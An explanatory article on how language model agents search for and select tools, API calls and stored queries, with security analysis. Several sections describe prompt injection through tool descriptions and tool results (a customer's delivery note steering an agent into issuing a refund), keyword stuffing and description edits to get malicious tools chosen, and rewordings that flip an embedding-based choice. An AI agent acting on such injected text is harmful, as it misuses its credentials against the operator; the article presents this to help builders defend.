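# Securing how language model agents choose tools, API calls and database queries

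## From a request to an action

A language model agent is a program in which a language model decides what other software should do. The model only produces text. To look up an order or send an email, it writes the name of an operation and the values to run it with, and ordinary code around the model runs the operation. Any operation the model can call this way is a tool. A tool may be a function in the same program, a stored database query, or a call to another company's API (the interface through which one program uses another).

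An agent with ten tools can read all their descriptions before every step, but several thousand descriptions would crowd everything else out of its context window, the limited stretch of text that a model can take in at once. Many builders therefore have software search the tools first. It compares the request with the description of every tool, by meaning rather than by shared words, and shows the model only the closest few. Because the search limits which tools the model can pick, securing the agent means knowing who can influence the search results and the model's choice, and what safeguards exist if either goes wrong.

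### Retrieval and selection

Each tool has a tool description, which consists of its name, explanatory text and a list of its arguments. The tool catalogue is the full set of tools an agent can search. An embedding model, usually a smaller network than the language model, turns each description into an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents the text. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that lie close together. *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* (2026) used the model text-embedding-ada-002, whose embeddings contain 1,536 numbers each. Descriptions rarely change, so the software can embed them in advance. It embeds each request when it arrives.

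The closeness comes from training. *MagicSelector* (2026), a tool-selection system, trained its embedding model on requests paired with the right tool and with wrong ones. Training moved each request's embedding closer to that of the right tool and further from those of the wrong ones.

The usual score is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings:

$$\text{cosine similarity}=\frac{\text{dot product of the two embeddings}}{\text{product of their lengths}}$$

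To get the dot product of $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, written $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}$, multiply the matching entries and add up the results. The length of $\mathbf{a}$ is written $\|\mathbf{a}\|$. The score runs from −1 to 1, and two embeddings that point the same way score 1. If the software has scaled every embedding to length 1, the score equals the dot product.

Retrieval, the first stage, keeps the *k* best-scoring tools. In notation close to that of Jawad and Brunel (2026), in *ToolFlood*, let $T$ be the catalogue, $m_t$ the description of tool $t$, and $\phi$ the embedding model. For a request $q$ the search returns

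$$R_k(q;T) = \underset{t\in T}{\operatorname{Top-}k}\ \cos\big(\phi(q),\phi(m_t)\big)$$

The number *k* is small. The tool finder in *TheMCPCompany* (2025) returns five tools unless the agent asks for a different number, and *Semantic Tool Discovery for Large Language Models* considered values from one to ten.

The user does not always write the text used to search for tools. In *TheMCPCompany*, the model writes the query that the agent sends to the tool finder. In *ToolLibGen* (2025), the model describes the function it needs, and the software embeds that description. Anything the model has already read, including text from strangers, can influence what it writes.

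In the second stage, selection, the language model picks one of the retrieved tools and fills in its arguments. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical prompt for this stage, which the model receives as a single string of text. The prompt begins with an instruction to choose the most suitable tool for the user's question, followed by the question and then the name and description of each retrieved tool. It ends with rules telling the model to choose exactly one tool from this list and output only its name.

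A model under those rules has to name a tool even when none fits. Other designs don't require this. Jawad and Brunel's agent may answer in words instead of choosing a tool, and the prompt in *ToolLibGen* includes a warning against relying too heavily on the retrieved candidates.

An executor, which is ordinary code, then runs the tool with a credential, such as an API key, a database login or an access token that represents the user. The request cannot access or change anything until this step. A company might give its agent one login that reaches every customer's records, or a token that reaches only the records of the person asking. The search and the selection work the same way in both cases. The result returns to the model as more text, and the model either answers the user or starts another round.

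### A worked example

Real embeddings are too long to work through by hand, but two numbers are enough to show the mechanism. Suppose a customer of an online shop asks what happened to an order they sent back, and the request has the embedding (0.6, 0.8). The shop's agent has three tools. Every vector below has length 1, so each score is just the dot product.

| Tool | Embedding | Calculation | Score |
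|---|---|---|---|
| `lookup_order` | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 | 0.96 |
| `issue_refund` | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.6 × 0.28 + 0.8 × 0.96 | 0.936 |
| `send_email` | (1, 0) | 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 | 0.60 |

The highest-scoring tool only reads a record, but the runner-up moves money. Moving money is a privileged operation, an action that requires authority the public lacks. The margin is the difference between two competing tools' scores for the same request, and here it is 0.024.

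The effect of that margin depends on *k*. With *k* = 1, it determines which tool the model receives, in this case only `lookup_order`. With *k* = 2, the model receives the descriptions of `lookup_order` and `issue_refund`, but not `send_email`, and may choose either tool regardless of their order in the search. A larger *k* therefore helps when the right tool ranks just below the top, but it also gives the model the refund tool when the user hasn't asked for a refund. The margin is also so narrow that a slight change of wording could reverse it.

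### Routers, caches and stored queries

Software that people wouldn't call tool search also uses the same matching to choose actions, and some of that software has no selection stage.

A router sends each request down one of several branches in a program. Semantic Router, a library from Aurelio, chooses the branch, or route, by comparing the request with sample phrases that a developer has written for each one. In the library's older documentation, Aurelio's *Semantic router*, a greeting that also mentions politics scores 0.859 for the politics route and 0.835 for small talk.

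Older versions could go straight from a match to a function call, with a language model supplying the arguments. Version 1.0 removed that feature, but Aurelio's *Migrating from 0.x to 1.0* shows developers how to rebuild it. The router picks the tool, and the program then forces the language model to supply arguments for that tool only. Version 1.0 also dropped the default threshold, the minimum score a route needed to count as a match. Unless the developer sets a threshold, a question about the capital of Australia, which the old version left unmatched, now goes to the closest route, however weak the resemblance. This matters a good deal if that route leads to a refund, though hardly at all for a chatbot's small talk.

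A semantic cache compares the new request with earlier requests. It reuses an earlier answer or action when the new request has a similar enough embedding, which saves the cost of running the model. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, write the rule as

$$\operatorname{match}(p_1,p_2)\ \text{is true when}\ \operatorname{sim}\big(f(p_1),f(p_2)\big)\ge\tau$$

where $f$ is the embedding model and $\tau$ a threshold. In the plain case, which *LaCache* (2026) describes, the server returns the stored response and the language model never runs. In the agents that Zhang and colleagues studied, the cache holds plans and tool calls, and on a match the agent executes them directly.

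If the shop's request went through such a cache with $\tau$ = 0.95, an earlier request with the embedding (0.8, 0.6) would match it, since the similarity is 0.96, and the agent would repeat the plan it made for that earlier customer. The earlier customer may well be a stranger, because providers often share one semantic cache among the separate customers of a service, according to Zhang and colleagues. They name AWS and Microsoft among the companies that have adopted the technique.

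In a third version, used for databases, a company stores queries that its staff have written, and the system finds the right one instead of letting a model write a query from scratch. Snowflake's *Cortex Analyst Verified Query Repository* describes such a store. When a user's question resembles a verified query, the product uses that query to generate its own SQL, the language in which programs query databases. Google's AlloyDB database accepts templates that link a type of question to a query with blanks for the particulars. The developer can therefore decide in advance what "near" and "good" mean in a question about homes near good schools.

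EnterpriseDB's *Semantic aliases* separates the steps most clearly. One function searches the stored queries by similarity to a description such as "find customer purchase history". Another runs a query by name, with its parameters and optionally under a database role, which determines what data the query can access.

### The Model Context Protocol

Many agents get their tool descriptions from other organisations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a widely used standard that servers follow to offer agents tools and their descriptions. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reported that MCP's software kits were downloaded more than 400 million times a month, four times the figure at the start of the year.

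The exchange has two main messages. The client, the software that runs the agent, sends `tools/list`, and the server replies with each tool's name, description and argument format. To run a tool, the client sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments. A developer can add embedding search on the client's side by collecting the lists from many servers, embedding the descriptions and searching them as above.

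Whoever runs a server therefore writes the text that determines how its tools score. Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the relevant part of the current specification, partly acknowledges this problem. It requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, the optional notes on how the tool behaves, unless they come from a trusted server. It also describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can find and invoke them on its own, and recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a call. The specification is firmer on servers, which must validate inputs and implement proper access controls. They may show each caller only the tools that the caller's authorisation permits.

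### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that a model treats as an instruction. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that uses a model to score CVs. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV to approve it, and the model may follow it. This attack is indirect because the candidate never had access to the system.

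David C's title compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form field and badly written software runs them. Developers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the attacker's text to the database strictly as data. Language models have no equivalent, because they predict the next piece of text from all the text so far and enforce no boundary between an instruction and the material it applies to. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

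An agent that searches for tools reads untrusted text in at least two places: the tool descriptions it sees during selection and the results it gets back after a call. In the shop example, `lookup_order` returns the customer's order record, which includes a delivery note the customer typed. If the customer words a refund request in that note the right way, the model may take it for an instruction, search for a refund tool, find `issue_refund` at the top of the list and call it. The shop then pays out money because of what a customer wrote in a delivery note, even though the search worked correctly.

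Security engineers named this pattern long before language models. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its authority to do what they aren't allowed to do themselves. The name comes from *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), which describes an incident at the computer company Tymshare. A compiler there (a program that translates source code) kept usage statistics in a system directory, where the operators had given it permission to write files. Users could also name a file for the compiler's debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing data was lost.

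Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler's design rather than to any single line of its code. The compiler had two sources of authority, the user's and its own, and no way to state which one it was using for which file. The engineers tried a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but they soon found applications that needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use capabilities. A capability is a single token that both identifies a file and authorises its holder to use it. Under this scheme, the user would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the user did not have.

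David C calls language models an "inherently confusable deputy". On this view, nobody can fully repair a model the way a programmer can repair a compiler, and designers should assume that a successful injection lets the attacker do anything the agent's tools can do. That assumption is pessimistic, but it is the right one when deciding whether to connect `issue_refund` to the agent.

### Similarity and permission

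Hardy also noticed that one mechanism determined which file the compiler would write to and another authorised the write. Agents have the same split, since embeddings and the model select the tool and the credential determines what it can do.

Cosine similarity measures how closely a request resembles a description, using only the embeddings of the two. It doesn't take into account who is asking, who owns the order, or how much the refund is. A customer with a valid claim and a thief who types the same sentence get the same score, so the score can't show whether the requester is authorized.

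Better embeddings do not close this gap. An ideal search would rank `issue_refund` first for every clear refund request, including a thief's, so improving the search makes the agent more reliable for both honest and dishonest users. A high similarity threshold does not close the gap either, because an explicit demand for money will easily exceed it.

Permission needs a separate check, using information the search did not have: who is asking, for which tool, and with which arguments. The MCP specification applies this reasoning to handles, which are identifiers that a server gives a model to pass back in later calls, for example to refer to a shopping basket. When the server knows who its callers are, a handle is "a name, not a capability", and the server should verify on every call that the caller may use it.

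## Choosing how the agent searches for tools

The choice of search method matters for security because it determines whose text controls which tools the model sees. No search method, however, can establish who is allowed to take an action, such as issuing a refund. A developer can use embedding search, load every tool into the prompt, match keywords, sort tools into groups that the model opens when it needs them, have a second model choose, or write fixed rules for a few actions. Most deployed products combine two or three of these methods.

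### Loading every tool

An agent with few tools doesn't need to search for them. Anthropic's *Tool search tool*, the documentation for the Claude API's built-in search, recommends ordinary tool calling for fewer than ten tools.

Beyond that size, tool definitions can take up much of the model's context window. Saha, Wang and Manoharan (2026) describe PayPal's internal agents, which have access to about 2,000 tools, in *Hybrid Semantic Tool Discovery for Enterprise MCP Gateway*. The definitions filled 140,200 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or 70% of a 200,000-token context window, before the user had typed anything.

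Accuracy also falls as the prompt includes more tools. In *HumanMCP*, Laddha, Changbencharoen and colleagues (2026) gave three small models 500 requests, each with the right tool and a varying number of wrong ones. With 10 tools in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash all picked the right one about 98% of the time. With 100 tools, their accuracy was about 88%. Only Gemini 2.0 Flash was tested with more than 100 tools, and its accuracy fell to 65% with 2,000.

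Larger models show the same pattern, though it is weaker in newer ones. In November 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* reported that, in internal tests on large MCP tool libraries, replacing the full list with tool search raised accuracy from 49% to 74% for Claude Opus 4 and from 79.5% to 88.1% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not report the number of tasks or the kind of search. The newer model gained about a third as much because it already handled the full list far better, so these gains probably don't carry over to the models of late 2026. Anthropic's current documentation still gives 30 to 50 tools as the point where Claude's accuracy drops.

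When an agent loads its whole tool catalogue into every conversation, an attacker who adds a tool doesn't need it to rank well in a search. The model reads the tool's description each time, even when the tool is irrelevant, and may follow any instructions hidden in it. However, attackers can't push legitimate tools off the list.

### Keyword and pattern search

Anthropic's built-in tool search has two variants. In one, Claude writes a regular expression, a text pattern such as `.*weather.*`, and the API returns tools that match it. In the other, Claude writes a query in plain language and the API ranks tools with BM25, a standard formula for keyword search. Both search the names and descriptions of tools and their arguments. Anthropic turns tool search on by default in its software development kit for agents.

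A request can include up to 10,000 searchable tools, and a search returns at most five by default. Claude can raise that limit as high as 10,000, so the limit doesn't reliably keep a dangerous tool out of the results. Tools that Claude finds also remain available on later turns, so a malicious tool has to appear in the results only once in a conversation.

BM25 adds up a contribution from each word *w* in the query *q*:

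$$\operatorname{score}(q,t)=\sum_{w\in q}\operatorname{IDF}(w)\,\frac{f(w,t)\,(k_1+1)}{f(w,t)+k_1\left(1-b+b\,\frac{|t|}{L}\right)}$$

Here $f(w,t)$ is the number of times the word *w* occurs in the text of tool *t*, $|t|$ is the length of that text, and *L* is the average length across the catalogue. IDF, the inverse document frequency, gives rare words more weight. For a word that occurs in *n* of the *N* tools, a common version is $\ln\big(1+\frac{N-n+0.5}{n+0.5}\big)$. The constant $k_1$ limits the benefit of repeating a word, and *b* sets the penalty for long texts. *LIBRA* (2026), a system that builds tool libraries, used the typical values $k_1=1.5$ and $b=0.75$.

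Suppose the online shop has grown to 1,000 tools, of which 4 mention "refund" and 200 mention "order". The two words then weigh 5.40 and 1.61. For the query "refund order", a description of average length that contains each word once scores 7.01. A description twice as long that also contains each word once scores only 4.84, but if its publisher uses each word three times, it scores 9.35 and ranks first. Further repetition soon adds little, since a word can never contribute more than 2.5 times its weight. A publisher gains more by covering many different words that users might type.

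Keyword search therefore does not rely on vector geometry, but it still ranks tools higher when their descriptions are stuffed with the right words. The attacker has to control a tool's name, description or argument text, and guess which words requests will use. Reviewers can at least see which words raised a tool's score, but they may struggle to tell stuffing from good practice because Anthropic advises developers to add keywords that match how users describe their tasks.

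Two companies with competing products have tested Anthropic's search. Arcade tried 25 everyday tasks, such as emailing a colleague, against 4,027 tools. The right tool appeared in the results for 14 tasks when the search used patterns and for 16 when it used BM25. Stacklok, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, reported a retrieval rate of 48% for Anthropic's search and 98% for its own, which combines keywords and embeddings. Neither company is neutral and Arcade's sample is small, but independent research gives a reason to expect problems.

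### Why requests and descriptions match poorly

People often describe what they want in different words from the ones tool publishers use to describe what their software does. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Retrieval Models Aren't Tool-Savvy* by building ToolRet, a benchmark of 7,615 requests and 43,215 tools drawn from more than 30 datasets. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap in wording between a request and the documentation of the right tools was 0.06, compared with 0.27 in MTEB, a general benchmark for text search.

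Both kinds of search performed poorly. The team's main score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when the right tools appear near the top of the first ten results. BM25 scored 22.3 and the best embedding model, NV-Embed-v1, scored 33.8. Several smaller embedding models did worse than BM25, including the popular all-MiniLM-L6-v2 at 16.3. These search failures also reduced the agents' success at tasks. On one part of a separate benchmark, GPT-3.5 completed 50.6% of tasks with tools found by an embedding model, 11.4 percentage points lower than with tools that people had picked in advance.

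When Shi and colleagues added a sentence to each request explaining what kind of tool to look for, BM25's score rose to 36.5 and NV-Embed-v1's rose to 42.7. But GPT-4o was given the right tools when it wrote those sentences, so part of the gain probably comes from leaking the answer.

Sengupta, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *ToolDreamer*, tried a fairer version of the same idea. Their example is a person planning a barbecue, who needs a weather forecast but never mentions weather. GPT-4.1 writes descriptions of hypothetical tools that would help with the request, and the software searches with those descriptions plus the request. On ToolRet, this raised BM25's score from 29.6 to 33.8 and that of an embedding model, Qwen3-8B, from 38.4 to 41.3, with no retraining. These scores are not comparable with the earlier ones because they searched each of ToolRet's three parts separately. Search time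 rose from 0.04 seconds to roughly 3 to 8.5 seconds.

The model writes the search text, so an attacker could also steer the search through something the model has already read, such as the delivery note in the shop example. The attacker would not need to control any tool in the catalogue.

Microsoft's *Tool search* describes a preview feature of Foundry, its platform for building agents, that finds tools with an enhanced form of keyword search. On the three parts of ToolRet, the feature found 40% to 46% of the right tools in its first ten results, compared with 25% to 32% for plain BM25. Developers can also give a tool extra text that the search indexes but the model never receives, such as "dashboard" and "reporting" for a tool that runs database queries. Microsoft reports that tuned text improved the retrieval hit rate by about 56%.

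At this scale, Microsoft says, "tool names and descriptions become ranking features". Developers can add search-only text to gain some control over the ranking, but Foundry also indexes the publisher's wording, so an outsider who stuffs a description with keywords can still affect the ranking. The model doesn't see search-only text, so an investigator who reads only what the model saw may be unable to tell why a tool ranked where it did.

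### Embedding and hybrid search

GitHub published the most direct comparison in November 2025, for its coding assistant Copilot. It measured how often the tool the model needed was already visible to it. The rate was 94.5% with embedding search, 87.5% with selection by a language model, and 69.0% with a static default list. A model can still call the wrong tool when the right one is visible. GitHub saw a similar pattern in live use, where the new method had the tool ready for 72% of calls and the old one for 19%. That test compared users of the early-release version of the VS Code editor with users of the standard version, and the two groups may well work differently.

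In *HumanMCP*, Laddha and colleagues also found that embeddings worked better than BM25. Gemini 2.0 Flash made the final choice from ten search results, drawn from 2,000 tools. Accuracy was 76% with embeddings and 59% with BM25. Putting every tool in the prompt gave 65%, so searching with BM25 was worse than not searching. The embedding model that beat BM25 here, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, lost to it on ToolRet. The team had first calibrated its search methods on separate pairs of requests and tools, which may explain part of the reversal. Developers can't tell from either benchmark which method will work better on their own catalogue, so they should test both.

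*Improving token efficiency in GitHub Copilot* (Caldwell and U, June 2026) describes Copilot's move to loading tool definitions on demand. Copilot first used the model providers' own search. Total token use for the median user's session fell by about 9% with GPT-5.4, 11% with GPT-5.5 and 18% with Anthropic's models. GitHub then replaced Anthropic's keyword matching with its own embedding search, which runs on the user's side. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the rate of user errors fell by a further 4%. This is close to a live trial of embeddings against keywords, although the change also moved where the search runs.

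The new search picks up tools that an MCP server adds during a session, so a check of the catalogue at the start no longer covers everything the model may find.

Amazon sells embedding search as a service. AWS's *Search for tools in your AgentCore gateway with a natural language query* describes a gateway that gives agents a single access point to many tools, including one for searching the others. The agent sends this search tool a request in plain language and receives a list of relevant tools. Developers must switch search on when they create the gateway, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway features*. Neither document gives accuracy figures.

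When the agent searches with embeddings, an attacker can still manipulate the results through the tool description, using any wording close enough in meaning to the query. A reviewer who looks for repeated keywords may therefore miss the attack.

Hybrid search runs both methods and merges the results. PayPal's system, SCOUT, uses reciprocal rank fusion, which ignores the scores and adds up positions:

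$$\operatorname{RRF}(t)=\sum_{r}\frac{1}{60+\operatorname{rank}_r(t)}$$

The sum runs over the two ranked lists. A tool ranked tenth by embeddings and second by BM25 scores 1/70 + 1/62 = 0.030. A tool ranked first in one list and missing from the other scores only 1/61 = 0.016.

Saha and colleagues illustrate the benefit with an employee who asks to send a Slack message at PayPal, which uses Microsoft Teams. BM25 finds nothing because no description contains "Slack", but the embedding half of the search finds the Teams tool. SCOUT placed a suitable tool in its top five for 43 of 45 test requests. However, even with no attacker involved, its first result for a request to generate code from a pull request (a proposed code change) was `approve_tests`, which approves a step in a workflow.

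To come first in a hybrid search, a malicious tool has to rank high in both the keyword and semantic lists, but one description can match both the words and the meaning of a query. Hybrid search therefore makes an attack with a single tool only modestly harder, though it may help more against floods of fake tools.

If SCOUT's embedding service fails, the system falls back to BM25 alone, and if the whole index is missing, the agent receives every tool. In either case, the agent may receive a tool that normally ranks too low to appear, so ranking a tool low is no substitute for blocking it.

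### Groups that the model opens

GitHub also groups tools into "virtual tools", which work like folders. Its software clusters tools by the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and a language model writes a summary of each cluster. GitHub cut about 40 built-in tools down to 13 that are always visible and put the rest in four groups. Together with embedding search, this raised success rates on coding benchmarks by 2 to 5 percentage points with GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

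OpenAI's *Tool search* describes two modes. In the hosted mode, the developer declares all the tools in advance, preferably in groups called namespaces. The model reads the name and description of each group and opens the ones it needs. OpenAI advises fewer than ten functions per group. An MCP server can also be a group.

Grouping functions affects security. If a developer leaves a function outside any group, the model receives its name and description from the start and needs the search only to load the argument list. An attacker's description can then reach the model without the search selecting it first.

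In the client-run mode, the model writes a search request and the developer's code does the lookup. The code can use embeddings or search only the tools that belong to one customer. It can also return tools that were absent from the original request, and OpenAI warns developers to expose only trusted definitions. Anthropic also leaves embedding search to the developer's code, but requires the request to include a definition of every tool that the code returns. A reviewer therefore has a complete list of the tools the model could have found.

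An attacker's first target is the group's description. If the developer writes it, an outsider has to get a tool into a group that the model will open anyway. If the group is an MCP server, the outsider may write both the group's description and the tools' descriptions. Clustering tools by similarity, as GitHub does, puts a malicious tool in the same group as the legitimate tools it imitates.

*Cartograph* (2026) ranks tools using summaries supplied by the catalogue's operator instead of text from the tools' publishers. The software embeds the summaries and averages the embeddings for each server. A search ranks the servers first, then the tools inside the best ones. How much influence publishers keep depends on how the operator produces the summaries. If a model merely paraphrased the publishers' text, they would keep much of their influence over the ranking.

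### A second model as the selector

A language model can infer that a request about a barbecue calls for a weather forecast, so some systems use one to choose tools from the catalogue or reorder a shortlist. The evidence for this approach is mixed. GitHub's model-based selection did worse than embeddings. On ToolRet, one specialised re-ranking model lowered the best embedding model's score from 33.8 to 28.9, and another raised it to 35.5. Sengupta and colleagues found that replacing reciprocal rank fusion with GPT-4.1 raised their best score from 42.5 to 46.5, but they warn that using a model adds cost and that it may ignore instructions or invent results. When GitHub asked a model to sort tools into groups, the model sometimes left tools out, so a legitimate tool can disappear even without an attack.

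The second model is given the same descriptions as the first, so one piece of injected text may manipulate both. The second model is an independent check only if it is given different text, such as summaries that the operator wrote.

### Fixed rules for a few actions

The shop could remove `issue_refund` from the search. Ordinary code would offer the model the tool only after a signed-in customer had opened the returns page for one of their own orders. No wording in a request or a tool description could then make the tool available. An attacker would have to change the facts the code checks, such as the login session or the order record. The model would still fill in the tool's arguments, so the refund amount needs its own check.

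The 69.0% coverage of GitHub's static list suggests that fixed rules scale badly, but they suit a handful of actions, and privileged operations are often few. Microsoft considers search a good default for rarely used tools and observes that these can be the ones that matter most, such as tools that replace a credential or apply a compliance exception. Search seems a poor default for credential and compliance tools like these, because similarity to a request is a weak reason to show them to a model, and writing a rule for each takes little work.

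Products more often support the opposite rule, which keeps a tool always visible. Anthropic suggests this for the three to five tools an agent uses most. Microsoft lets developers pin critical tools, and Foundry also pins tools automatically when a user's agent calls them often. Pinning works well for a tool that looks up company policy. Automatic pinning is risky because a malicious tool that is chosen in enough searches could become permanently visible.

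Approval rules also have to check the name of the specific tool being called. SCOUT and Foundry send calls to tools found by search through one general tool, which PayPal calls `execute_tool` and Microsoft calls `call_tool`. A rule that checks only the general tool's name would treat a refund and an order lookup alike.

### Choosing by size, openness and harm

The size limits in the table follow the vendors' advice, and the rest of the table is a judgement based on the evidence above. A catalogue counts as open if outsiders can write or change any text that the search or the model reads. Most catalogues with third-party MCP servers are open by this definition.

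| Catalogue size | Open to outsiders? | Harm of a wrong call | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about 10 tools | No | Low | Load every tool |
| Up to about 10 tools | No | High | Load the harmless tools; offer each privileged one by a fixed rule |
| About 10 to a few hundred | No | Low | Keep the most used tools loaded; search or group the rest |
| Several hundred or more | No | Low | Hybrid search, tested against BM25 and embeddings alone on real requests |
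| More than about 10 | No | High | Search the harmless tools only; offer privileged ones by fixed rules |
| Any size | Yes | Low | Search text that the operator has written or reviewed; group tools by publisher |
| Any size | Yes | High | Fixed rules for privileged tools, and no outside tools or descriptions in the same conversation |

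## How small changes in an embedding change the action

In the shop example, `lookup_order` beat `issue_refund` by 0.024. If a customer words the same request differently, the embedding changes slightly, and `issue_refund` may then rank first. We can use geometry to calculate the shortest distance the embedding has to move before that can happen, but we have to measure how far real rewordings move it and in which direction.

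### The tipping point between two tools

Let $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$ be the embeddings of two tools and $\mathbf{q}$ the embedding of the request, all of length 1. Tool *a* leads by

$$m=\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{q}\cdot\mathbf{b}=\mathbf{q}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})$$

If a rewording moves the request by a vector $\mathbf{d}$, the margin becomes $m+\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})$. Tool *b* draws level only when $\mathbf{d}\cdot(\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b})$ falls to $-m$. The size of a dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths, so a flip requires

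$$\|\mathbf{d}\|\ \ge\ \frac{m}{\|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|},\qquad \|\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}\|=\sqrt{2-2\,\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}}$$

Any shorter move leaves tool *a* in front, whatever its direction.

For the two shop tools, $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ is (0.52, −0.36), which has length 0.632. The request's embedding therefore has to move at least 0.024/0.632 = 0.038, a turn of 2.2 degrees, to put the refund tool first. A rewording whose embedding has a cosine similarity of 0.9993 with the original could be enough.

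The division matters when a developer compares pairs of tools. A margin of 0.024 between two tools with nearly opposite embeddings could fall to zero after a move of only 0.012, about a third of the distance.

The same test applies to the edge of the search results. If the *k*-th tool scores $s_k$ and the next one $s_{k+1}$, they cannot swap unless the request moves by at least

$$\frac{s_k-s_{k+1}}{\|\mathbf{t}_k-\mathbf{t}_{k+1}\|}$$

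where $\mathbf{t}_k$ and $\mathbf{t}_{k+1}$ are their embeddings. To guarantee that the whole list stays the same, the developer has to take the smallest such value over every pair of a retrieved tool and an unretrieved one, because a tool further down the ranking sometimes needs a shorter move. With *k* = 2 in the shop, `issue_refund` leads `send_email` by 0.336 and lies 1.2 away from it, so the list holds until the request has turned 16 degrees. The list is steady, but it includes the refund tool.

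### Why direction matters

If two tools have embeddings with $\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{b}=0.90$, they lie 0.447 apart. With a margin of 0.02, the request's embedding needs to move only 0.045 toward the other tool to flip the choice. A rewording with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to the original request moves the embedding by $\sqrt{2-2\times0.95}=0.316$, about seven times as far. A move of that size can flip the choice, but whether it does depends on its direction.

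However, only the part of the move along $\mathbf{a}-\mathbf{b}$ affects the choice. A random move in *n* dimensions typically has $1/\sqrt{n}$ of its length along any one fixed direction. With 1,536 dimensions, that is 0.316/39.2, or about 0.008. A flip needs more than five times as much, which a random move would produce less than once in ten million tries. With the 384 dimensions of the small model all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the typical shift doubles to 0.016, and the chance of a flip rises to roughly one in 300.

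Real rewordings move embeddings in non-random directions. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026), a study of models that embed both text and images, found that adding the word "not" moved the text embedding by 31% of its length, about as far as the rewording above. It moved the embeddings of different concepts in similar directions. The average cosine similarity between these moves was 0.62, whereas random moves would have averaged close to zero.

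Suppose, for illustration, that rewordings spread over 50 directions instead of 1,536, and that the direction separating the two tools is among them. The typical shift along that direction is then 0.045, which equals the distance needed to change the choice, so about one rewording in six changes it. A high-dimensional embedding makes such changes less likely only to the extent that rewordings spread across all the dimensions.

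A deliberate change depends far less on chance than an accidental one. An attacker who can move the embedding by 0.316 needs only 14% of that movement to be in the direction that changes the action. Someone who can try many wordings and keep the best will usually find one that achieves this.

### What flips the choice without an attacker

Embedding models derived from large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding, now lead the main search benchmarks. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) tested how well these models handle misspelled and reworded queries. The models handled misspellings better than older, smaller models derived from BERT, but synonyms still hurt retrieval across model families. Paraphrasing did the most harm on datasets with short queries, and requests to an agent are often short. Larger Qwen3 models tended to be more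 robust.

Results for one model don't carry over to others. *Are LLM-Based Retrievers Worth Their Cost?* (2026) tested four retrievers with the same wording changes on a benchmark of hard questions. GTE-Qwen2 scored about 5% higher after synonym replacement, while the other three showed quite different patterns.

In *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (2026), a question-answering system searched with the older embedding model Contriever. Its accuracy on one question set fell from 37.6% to 23.0% when the questions had spelling errors, and to 17.9% when people reworded them. Returning more results may not help much. In the product searches of *PersonalQuery-Benchmark* (2026), it did not bring back enough of the products that writing errors had pushed out.

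A rewrite can reverse an instruction or change a number in it while hardly moving its embedding. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a production "drift guard", a check meant to raise an alarm when a rewritten instruction no longer means the same as the original. The guard raised the alarm when the cosine similarity between the two fell below 0.60. It caught none of the 56 meaning-changing rewrites Frias gave it, because all of them scored at least 0.832. One rewrite changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.9608. The guard did even worse when "must" became "should" or when a quantity changed.

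The test sets were small, and Frias audited only one deployed system from end to end. Some embedding models also did much better. When reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original, the best two of nine configurations distinguished them fairly well, but the deployed one did not.

*A Comprehensive Taxonomy of Negation for NLP and Neural Retrievers* (2025) compares 20 models. Nearly all of those that embed the query and the document separately did poorly on negation. Cross-encoders, which read both texts together and output one score, mostly did well. A cross-encoder is too slow to run on a whole catalogue, but using one to check a shortlist could partly fix the problem. Without such a check, the refund tool may rank first when a customer writes that they don't want a refund, only news of their parcel.

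Embedding models also have trouble telling numbers apart. The 13 models tested in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) picked the text with the right number 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. For four-digit integers, they did no better than guessing. If a shop handles $20 and $2,000 refunds with different tools, embedding search isn't a reliable way to choose between them.

If a tool's description changes and the request doesn't, the description's embedding must move by at least the margin between the two tools' scores to change the choice, because the request's embedding has length 1. In the shop example, that margin is 0.024, and a routine edit can easily move the embedding that far. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (2026) cites an earlier finding that editing descriptions can raise a tool's use more than tenfold, which is why attackers write descriptions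 to get their tools chosen.

Edits also affect the selection stage, where no embedding is involved. In one case from *AgentRobustBench* (2026), a user wanted to book a meeting with all employees who weren't travelling. The testers paraphrased the description of the staff-list tool without changing its meaning for human readers. The model interpreted the new wording to mean that it couldn't filter the list afterwards, and gave up on the task.

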